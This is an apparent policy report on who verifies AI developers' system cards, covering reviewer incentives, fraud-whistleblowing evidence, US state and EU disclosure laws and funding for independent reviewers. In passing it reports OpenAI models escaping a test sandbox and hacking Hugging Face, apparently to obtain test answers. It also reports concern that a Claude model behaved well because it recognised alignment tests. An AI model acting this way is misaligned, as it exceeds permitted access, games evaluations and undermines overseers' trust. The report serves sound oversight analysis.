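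Relying on complaints works less well for system cards, because many errors in a card have no victim who would notice them. Outside evaluators ran into refusals in their own tests of Fable 5, which is how they noticed that its filters distorted its benchmark scores. But no customer would notice if a developer left a failed sabotage test out of its card. A flaw in a biological safeguard might not prompt a complaint until someone had exploited it, which would be too late.

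People must also find it worthwhile to raise alarms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, identifies three obstacles: the AI field lacks a culture of reporting flaws, has few channels for doing so, and gives outside evaluators no legal protection. In a talk on the same work, Longpre (2025) proposed borrowing from software security, where companies run reporting schemes and pay people who find vulnerabilities. In the payoff test, a reporting channel raises q because a finding reaches someone who can act on it, legal protection lowers c, and payment adds r. The proposal mainly covers flaws in AI systems, but a developer could handle errors in its system cards the same way.

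Routine inspection removes the free-rider problem for the reviewer, who is paid whether or not the review finds anything. Inspectors also don't have to check every claim. Khuu and colleagues counted 74 claims in the GPT-5 card. If five of the claims in such a card were false, an inspector who picked ten at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one false claim. That may be enough to make a developer more careful, if the inspector can recognise a false claim and being caught has consequences. However, an inspector on a fixed salary has less to gain from looking hard.

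It seems sensible to inspect claims that depend on private evidence or concern rare disasters, and to rely on complaints for faults that show up in ordinary use.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

Like system cards, company accounts are written by the company itself, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case. In 64 cases the company's own governance exposed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. The percentages below refer to the other 152.

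No group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, have a formal duty to look but exposed fewer than one might expect, at 10.5% and 7%. Law firms and shareholders exposed 3% each. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

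They then tested which incentives and advantages could explain the pattern. A group with a financial reward for exposing fraud was 23 percentage points more likely to expose it, and a group whose members could benefit in their careers was 11.5 points more likely. Groups without direct access to inside information were 15 points less likely. These results fit the payoff test fairly well, because access affects both p and c, while money and career prospects add to the reviewer's return. The effect of access disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a big enough fraud justifies a long search.

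Employees and auditors who exposed fraud often suffered for it. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. An independent reviewer who relies on a developer for access or fees faces a similar risk.

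Journalists fared better. Within a year of breaking the story, 18% had been promoted, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs. None had been demoted, compared with 12% of those colleagues. However, there were only 17 such journalists, and nearly all worked for the most prestigious newspapers and magazines, which may have had the credibility and income to withstand pressure. When *Fortune* was preparing its first critical article about Enron, three Enron executives flew to New York to try to persuade the editors that the reporter was wrong.

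### What rewards and duties changed

The best evidence that financial rewards encourage people to expose fraud comes from health care. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Because the government pays for so much American health care, health-care employees have a much better chance of a reward than most employees. In one sample of frauds, employees exposed 41% of those in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

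Dyck and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the difference between health care and other industries. Employees might be more willing to speak up in any regulated industry, or might see more of what executives do in companies with fewer layers of management. The difference remained after they allowed for both. Rewards also didn't seem to attract weak cases, since the proportion of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere. In their summary of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) recommended extending similar rewards to corporate fraud in general.

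Without such a law, even valuable information can be hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew about it. He first bet against its shares, then stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. A short seller and a newspaper both refused to pay him, and the government wouldn't hire him as a consultant. All he got was a small consulting contract from a lawyer. Other people could have benefited from his information, but he had almost no lawful way to share in that benefit.

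Legal duties also seem to have mattered. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made them less dependent on the managers they audited. The share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%, while the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that new legal protection for whistleblowers had any effect. The data end in 2004, two years after the reforms, and other things changed in the same period, including the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Still, the results suggest that a duty to look for problems can work if those who hold it are accountable for what they miss, and that protecting critics from punishment may not be enough.

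The comparison with system cards has limits. The study covers only frauds that came to light, and most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Many errors in system cards will be honest mistakes, which insiders may not recognise as errors. Health-care whistleblowers receive a share of recovered money, but correcting a card normally recovers no money, so someone else would have to fund a prize.

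### Whether higher stakes will bring more checking

As models become more dangerous, more people should want to check system cards. A government that fears engineered pathogens has a strong reason to read the biology chapter, and so do investors who could lose money in a disaster. Developers may put more effort into documents that people rely on more. AI tools could also let developers and reviewers repeat more experiments and read more transcripts.

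In the invented case, if the benefit to society were ten times larger, at $100 million, the reviewer's expected gain would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. The reviewer would then do the review without a prize. But this assumes p and q stay the same, and higher stakes could lower both.

The value of p is the chance that the card contains a material error multiplied by the chance that a reviewer would find it. If these chances are 40% and 50%, p is 0.2, as before. Now suppose that the stakes rise tenfold and the developer has more to lose from admitting a high risk, because the government might intervene or a rival might overtake it. The chance of an error doubles to 80%, but the developer also withholds more information, so the chance of finding the error falls to 10%. That makes p 0.08 and the reviewer's expected gain $40,000. Because the review costs $60,000, nobody would do it, even though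 it would now be worth $800,000 to society, four times as much as before.

With these stakes and this error rate, a review would be worth doing if the reviewer had at least a 15% chance of finding an error, though different figures would change that threshold. The reviewer's chance depends heavily on access to evidence, so greater public worry about AI will not lead to more checking if reviewers cannot see the transcripts they need.

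Developers are likely to withhold more, sometimes for good reasons. As AI speeds up research, they will have more technical secrets to protect from competitors, and some details could help attackers. They can also have bad reasons, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from the good ones. For about 50 years, tobacco companies concealed evidence that their products were harmful. That doesn't show that AI developers are doing the same, and they have published some unwelcome results. An honest developer can also publish a misleading card, and outside criticism could then help the developer's employees see the risk.

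Reviewers are also short of time. If a review of an Anthropic card took three months, as the review of DeepMind's safety case did, it might come out just as the next model did. The developer could then reply that the criticism concerned an old product, which lowers q. The criticism would still be useful if the new card relied on the same tests or reasoning, but the reviewer would have to show that it did.

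The record so far doesn't show a steady decline. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two lapses in spring 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Some people argue that the companies' promise to the White House did not require them to publish at launch. Since then both companies have published cards for their flagship models. Reed and colleagues noticed an improvement, but Simula found omissions in Anthropic's June card.

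Some outsiders are getting better access. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare the model for them. It also reports the January 2026 launch of AVERI, an organisation led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage that argues for audits with secure access to private information. From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, though Anthropic will have published several more cards by then if it keeps to its 2026 pace.

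So far, the people who most want scrutiny can rarely carry it out or gain from it. Voters may want a biological safeguard checked, but they lack the expertise and the evidence. A developer's employees may have both, yet risk their jobs if they speak up. A journalist can build a career on exposing a serious error, though they may never see the records that reveal it. Public concern gives more people a reason to ask for checks, but someone still has to give reviewers the evidence and make the work worth their time.

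## Governments: duties, powers and staff to check what developers publish

Unlike most outside reviewers, governments can order a developer to hand over evidence and pay specialists to examine it. Since September 2025, three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, and the European Union can now enforce similar rules. These laws do much more to make developers publish than to ensure that anyone in government reads the result.

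### Why an agency may leave a card unread

Officials usually have no duty to read system cards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the serious-incident reports that developers send it. But no agency has to read system cards or reply to someone who finds an error in one. Developers must post their cards on a website but don't have to send them to the state. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same rules.

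Officials also have little to gain by checking system cards voluntarily. If an error in a card causes no visible harm, nobody is likely to ask why the agency missed it. An official who challenges a card faces a company with more lawyers and technical staff, and will be embarrassed if the company is right.

The agencies also have other work. California and Illinois gave the job to their emergency-management agencies, which also prepare for natural disasters. New York gave it to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Few people can judge a virology test or a sabotage experiment, and AI companies want to hire them too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, though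 that is too few people to show a trend.

A government may also prefer not to find problems. AI companies bring jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and a government that fears falling behind may worry more about slowing them down than about errors in a system card. California's SB 53 and New York's law each open by declaring their own state the world leader in AI innovation. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor signed a weaker text than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry.

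*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Illinois legislators passed one anyway, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), though staffing an agency to enforce such a law is harder than voting for it.

### What the laws require

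The state laws apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and outsiders' role in them. A system card can serve as this report.

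"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

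The table compares SB 53 with the final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and with Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The last column covers the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

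| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| What large developers disclose | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, serious incidents | As California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit | Model documentation; under the code, a safety report for models with "systemic risk" |
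| Who receives it | The public gets the framework and transparency report; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | The public, as in California; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the rest | The public, as in California, plus a redacted audit report; the emergency agency gets the rest | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or the framework, unless made in good faith and reasonable | As California | As California | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
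| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A card can satisfy the state laws and still be hard to check. Developers only have to publish summaries, which need not include sample sizes, example questions or a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues found that gaps of this kind made the 2025 reports hard to assess. Developers may also redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, but no agency has to check the justification. Illinois does require machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification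 of model claims", which would help anyone comparing many cards.

The laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing a card. The state receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from public-records laws.

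According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the code give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. Officials therefore see the developer's argument for release before the model comes out, but the public may never see it. Unlike most readers, the AI Office could compare each private report with the public system card and ask the developer to explain every difference.

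The AI Office also has help from a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. Officials would find an alert from the panel harder to ignore than criticism from a blogger.

### False statements and fines

The state bans on false statements cover only what a developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk and whether it follows its framework. They probably wouldn't cover other problems in a card, such as OpenAI's incorrect health scores for Astra or a flattering comparison of sycophancy scores.

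A false statement about catastrophic risk can be lawful, but only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a false claim could still break the law if it had no reasonable basis for the belief. An attorney general would probably need internal emails and test records to prove the developer had no such basis.

The state fines are small for companies of this size, and $1 million alone is not a good reason to delay a profitable release. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, for example, earns that much about every 26 minutes, while the EU's 3% maximum fine would cost it $600 million. State fines could add up over several violations, and a public finding that a company had misled the state might do more damage than the fine.

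The EU's powers are also broader because the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incomplete information, even if every sentence is true (European Commission, *Article 101*). It can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). However, the provision on misleading information applies to what a developer tells the Commission, so a misleading sentence in a public card would not automatically fall under it.

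Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an annual audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the part of the Act that requires transparency reports and bans false statements. An auditor with access to unredacted documents would therefore have good reason to compare a card with the records behind it.

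It is less clear whether auditors will do so, because they need only report whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the state of its internal controls. The state also receives a redacted copy of the report and has no right under the Act to demand the full version, so its own experts could see no more than everyone else.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people,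 sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

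Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The earlier model's results are a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim but don't refute it, because a model can beat all its competitors on such a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

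The legal question is mainly what the framework required on the day of release. Under SB 53, failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation from making a false statement about it, and the good-faith exception covers only false statements. So if the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a defence under the statute's wording. Internal documents from before the release could show whether OpenAI's staff already read the framework this way or adopted the reading when they needed it. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days, but OpenAI would say that it had only clarified the wording.

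The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for this policy, since a public investigation can harm a company that has done nothing wrong. But under the policy, outsiders can't tell whether the office is investigating a complaint or has never opened it.

The Midas Project built its complaint by comparing a system card with a framework, both of which anyone can download, and raised a serious legal question within days. States could probably get more checks like this at little cost if the people who do them knew they would get an answer.

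### An attack the state did not need to hear about

California's officials must read incident reports, but the reporting rules leave out a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI made the attack public, but according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

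SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke the model into deceiving OpenAI. But the other conditions might have ruled the attack out anyway.

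A containment failure is some of the best evidence about a developer's controls, but none of the three state laws expressly requires a system card to mention one. Leaving it out could still be illegal if the omission made the card's other statements misleading, but someone outside the company would have to know about the incident before the law could be enforced. Signatories to the EU code have a stricter duty. According to BCLP, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days.

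State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't finished. A modest amendment would help by requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment that affects another organisation, whether or not anyone is hurt, and to describe it in their next system card.

### Consumer-protection law

Governments can also use older laws against deceptive commercial claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces one such law, and states have similar ones. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Florida has sued OpenAI.

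Consumer law covers some errors that the new AI laws don't cover. A false health benchmark score could matter to a buyer even if it has no bearing on catastrophic risk, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It does have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. That is plausible for a score in an advertisement, but much less so for a virology result on page 140 of a card that few customers open. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless it broke a specific rule or an earlier order. Consumer law therefore works better against inflated claims about a product than against omissions from a safety argument.

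### Who would do the verifying

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The Act is much stronger on disclosure than on verification. It gives no agency the power to inspect a developer, test a model or order an audit, beyond whatever the attorney general can obtain in an investigation.

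In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues recommended that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also said the state should decide early, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. More detailed frameworks might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

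Two California bills proposed ways to use private expertise. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register could help a small agency find qualified auditors, but it wouldn't pay them or make them independent of the companies they audit.

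New York's law is the best suited to building a permanent team. It creates an office to implement the law, lets the state recover the cost from large developers and allows the office to make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. Illinois also charges developers for running its law, but California's SB 53 contains no such charge. Because the three laws are so similar and the cards are public, the states could share one group of specialists, such as virologists, whose reviews would be equally useful to each state.

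### Getting someone to read the cards

The most useful change would be a deadline for developers to reply publicly to complaints. Anyone could submit a complaint that quotes the disputed claim, gives the evidence against it and names the duty the developer may have broken. Agency staff would have, say, 30 days to decide whether the complaint has enough evidence to need an answer. If it does, the developer would have another 30 days to publish either a correction or a defence of the claim. The agency would then publish its own view.

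In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, this would have put OpenAI's interpretation and the evidence for it on the record, while the attorney general could still have kept any investigation secret. The agency would need to reject vague or repeated complaints quickly, or rivals and campaigners could overwhelm it. It should also publish each rejection with a one-sentence explanation, so that people can see whether it applies the same standard to everyone.

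The agency could also review a random sample of cards in depth to catch problems that complaints miss. If each review took four person-months, as the review of DeepMind's safety case did, eight specialists spending half their time on reviews could complete 12 a year. If the covered developers published 30 cards a year, each card would have a 40% chance of review, and a developer that published four would have about an 87% chance of having at least one reviewed.

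If a reviewer would catch a given false statement half the time, the chance of exposure is 20%, and with a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $200,000. Sampling would therefore work much better if the agency also named the developers when it published its findings, or if the legislature raised the fines. The reviewers would also need a legal right to see the evidence behind the claims they choose, because otherwise the agency would be paying them for checks that bloggers already do.

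An annual assessment of developers' cards would cost less and might not need a new law. From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois has a similar provision from 2029. Either state could use its report to compare cards, list unanswered complaints and name the developers that leave out sample sizes. California's annual report covers only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. A yearly report will come too late to affect most releases, but developers might still improve their next card to avoid criticism.

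Governments also buy AI models. A state could refuse to buy one for sensitive work unless an independent reviewer had checked the relevant parts of its card. The buyer would benefit directly from the check, like the hospital group in the earlier example, but the legislature could also require the buyer to publish the result. A small state's contract may be worth too little to change a developer's behaviour, so several states would have more influence if they adopted the same requirement. It makes more sense to start with uses such as emergency services, where a wrong claim could lead to deaths, than to cover every chatbot subscription, which would soon turn the check into a formality.

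The federal government is a bigger customer, but its contracts could also reduce disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a federal contract with strict secrecy terms might override some of California's disclosure rules.

Finally, a legislature could let private citizens sue to enforce the law. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. Such a right would help when an attorney general is too busy or too friendly with the industry to act. But it would also give developers a reason to admit less, because any frank sentence in a card could be used as evidence against them.

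It seems better to give people a narrower right to ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing document or correct a false statement. They could recover their legal costs if they won, but not claim damages. Ruling out damages would make developers less afraid to be candid and give lawyers less reason to bring weak cases. Investors and users who have suffered losses may still be able to sue under other laws.

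### Objections

Developers may produce documents that comply with the law but tell readers very little. SB 53 may encourage this, because a company is less likely to break a vague framework than a precise one. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that the law requires too little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. The law punishes a company for breaking its promises, but usually not for replacing them with weaker ones. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models passed certain thresholds.

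The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require basic information such as the number of test runs, which will be useful whatever the next model can do. New York's law is slightly better here because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. New York's office can also make further rules without new legislation.

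Political misuse is harder to prevent. An attorney general could pursue an unpopular company for publicity or go easy on a donor, and even an investigation that finds nothing takes up a company's time and money. Selecting companies for review at random and publishing the criteria for handling complaints would make it harder to single one out. The state laws already require the attorney general to go to court to collect the main penalties, so one official cannot impose them alone. Requiring an agency to explain why it dropped a complaint would also make it harder to protect a favoured company.

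The cost to developers would be modest. Suppose an office employs 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, and six developers share the bill equally. Each would pay $1 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and much less for the largest. Developers would also spend staff time answering questions. The burden on government is harder to measure, because specialists who read system cards have less time to test models themselves, and testing may be more valuable for some risks.

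Companies also complain about having to follow several sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. They require nearly the same contents in a transparency report, so one system card can serve for all three. The remaining differences are manageable. For example, California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but a company can meet the shorter deadline in all three states. All three laws also provide for developers to follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead.

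Overlap can even help, because one state might take up a complaint that another ignores. But each state may assume that the others are reading the cards, which is the free-rider problem again. The states could avoid this by agreeing which of them will review which developer each year.

### Why foreign governments may care more and see less

A catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people anywhere, while most of the profits and tax revenue stay in the United States. A government with no leading AI company of its own has less to lose from criticising one, and less reason to think of developers as national assets in a race. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want assurance about safety testing before they allow a model into their countries, and to want reports when a model does serious harm there.

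Foreign officials can read public system cards, but they usually can't compel an American company to hand over its test records. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, among others, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Developers can also redact text to protect US national security, and the redacted text may be what another country's biosecurity officials want.

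The EU has leverage over developers because they want to sell to its large market. It can demand documents and access to models, and fine a company based on its worldwide revenue. If a smaller country made the same demands, the developer might launch elsewhere. Britain has instead built technical expertise in its AI Security Institute, which has tested Anthropic's models before release. Such testing can reveal a lot, but where it depends on the developer's consent, the institute has to consider whether it would lose access to the next model if it criticised the developer harshly in public.

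Smaller countries could pool their money and specialists, publish joint reviews of the most important cards and refuse as a group to buy models from developers who won't answer questions. But a government that wants to promote a domestic AI company has a reason to exaggerate an American rival's mistakes, so its reviewers should publish enough evidence for others to check their work.

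## Independent reviewers: money, access, protection and the right to publish

Independent reviewers can't demand records as a government can, and a developer can usually end their access at any time. To do the job well, they need an income that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, evidence from inside the company, the right to publish what they find, and protection if the company objects. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate much of this with outside evaluators after promising to let some of them work in the companies' offices.

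### Who should pay for reviews

A developer can hire its own reviewers, as companies hire accountants to audit their books. It has the money and the records, so the work can start quickly. But a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out less obvious conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the developer or hoping for a job there. They also note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Reviewers can manage some of these conflicts themselves. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, excludes staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

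Donations avoid the problem of contracts. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At $300,000 a year per specialist, a review that takes four person-months would cost about $100,000, so that sum could pay for roughly 700 reviews if METR did nothing else. Few other groups can raise so much, and donors can lose interest. METR also still needs the developers' cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that free computing and work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

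A government could instead charge every large developer a levy and have an independent board use the money to pay reviewers. New York and Illinois already recover the cost of running their AI laws from developers. If the board spent $100,000 on each of 30 cards a year, six developers splitting the bill equally would each owe $500,000 a year. A developer could no longer choose its reviewer or punish one by withholding the next contract. The board would hold that power, so it should publish its reasons for each choice and rotate reviewers between developers.

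### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested something close to this on factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They chose 233 of the plants at random for new rules, assigned auditors to those plants at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

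Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

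The result is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that different rules can stop most of it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, because the experiment also changed how auditors were assigned, how much they were paid and how their work was checked. The plants also had a reason to clean up, since the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. A review of a system card will likewise have less effect if nobody with the power to act on it reads it.

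Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. An engineer can recheck the same chimney with an instrument, but two competent, honest reviewers may disagree about whether a risk is "low". A levy-funded pool could still copy the repeat checks by paying a second team to redo part of a random sample of reviews. The second team would look for tests that the first team misread or never opened, and would not reassess matters of judgement. Random assignment will be harder until more people can do the work. The board has no real choice if only two groups can judge a virology test and one of them helped to design it.

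### Prizes for confirmed errors

Prizes would attract people whom no board would think of hiring. In the earlier invented example, a prize of about $250,000 per confirmed error was enough to make a $60,000 review worthwhile. A real scheme would also need someone to decide which errors count. That shouldn't be the developer, which would be judging its own card, or a sponsor who wants to embarrass the developer.

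A panel of three specialists could judge whether a reported error earns a reward, if they received the same fee whatever they decided. Claims could go through the same steps as the proposed complaints to state agencies, except that the claimant would also have to show that the error was material. A small fixed reward for lesser mistakes, such as a wrong number in a table, would give claimants less reason to argue that every mistake is material.

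False alarms could overwhelm such a panel, because anyone can now ask a language model to write a plausible criticism in minutes. Requiring a deposit would discourage careless claims. Suppose the prize is $300,000 and a careless claim has a 1% chance of winning. If entry is free, submitting the claim is worth $3,000 on average. If the reviewer must put down $5,000 and loses it when the claim fails, they lose $1,950 on average. A careful reviewer with an 80% chance of winning would still expect to gain $239,000, before their own costs. The panel should return the deposit if a failed claim raised a reasonable doubt, or people without savings will stay away. It should also bar anyone who helped write the card from sharing in a prize, so that nobody can profit from planting a mistake.

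Prizes also steer people towards faults they can prove from public text, and they don't reward reviews that find no faults. They therefore work best as a supplement to reviews funded in advance.

### What more access allows a reviewer to establish

| What the reviewer has | What they can establish | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The published card | Whether the conclusions follow from the reported results | Whether the developer reported the results accurately or left some out |
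| Private evidence that the developer selects | Whether the card matches that evidence, and whether the redactions seem justified | What the developer chose not to hand over |
| A place inside the company | Which other records exist and how staff interpret them | Anything the team had no time to examine or that staff kept from it |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what private evidence adds. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR (2025) read the unredacted text and an internal critique of it, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. It also judged that the redactions were justified on balance, which nobody could have determined from the public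 version.

METR (2026) next reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so it suspected there was more.

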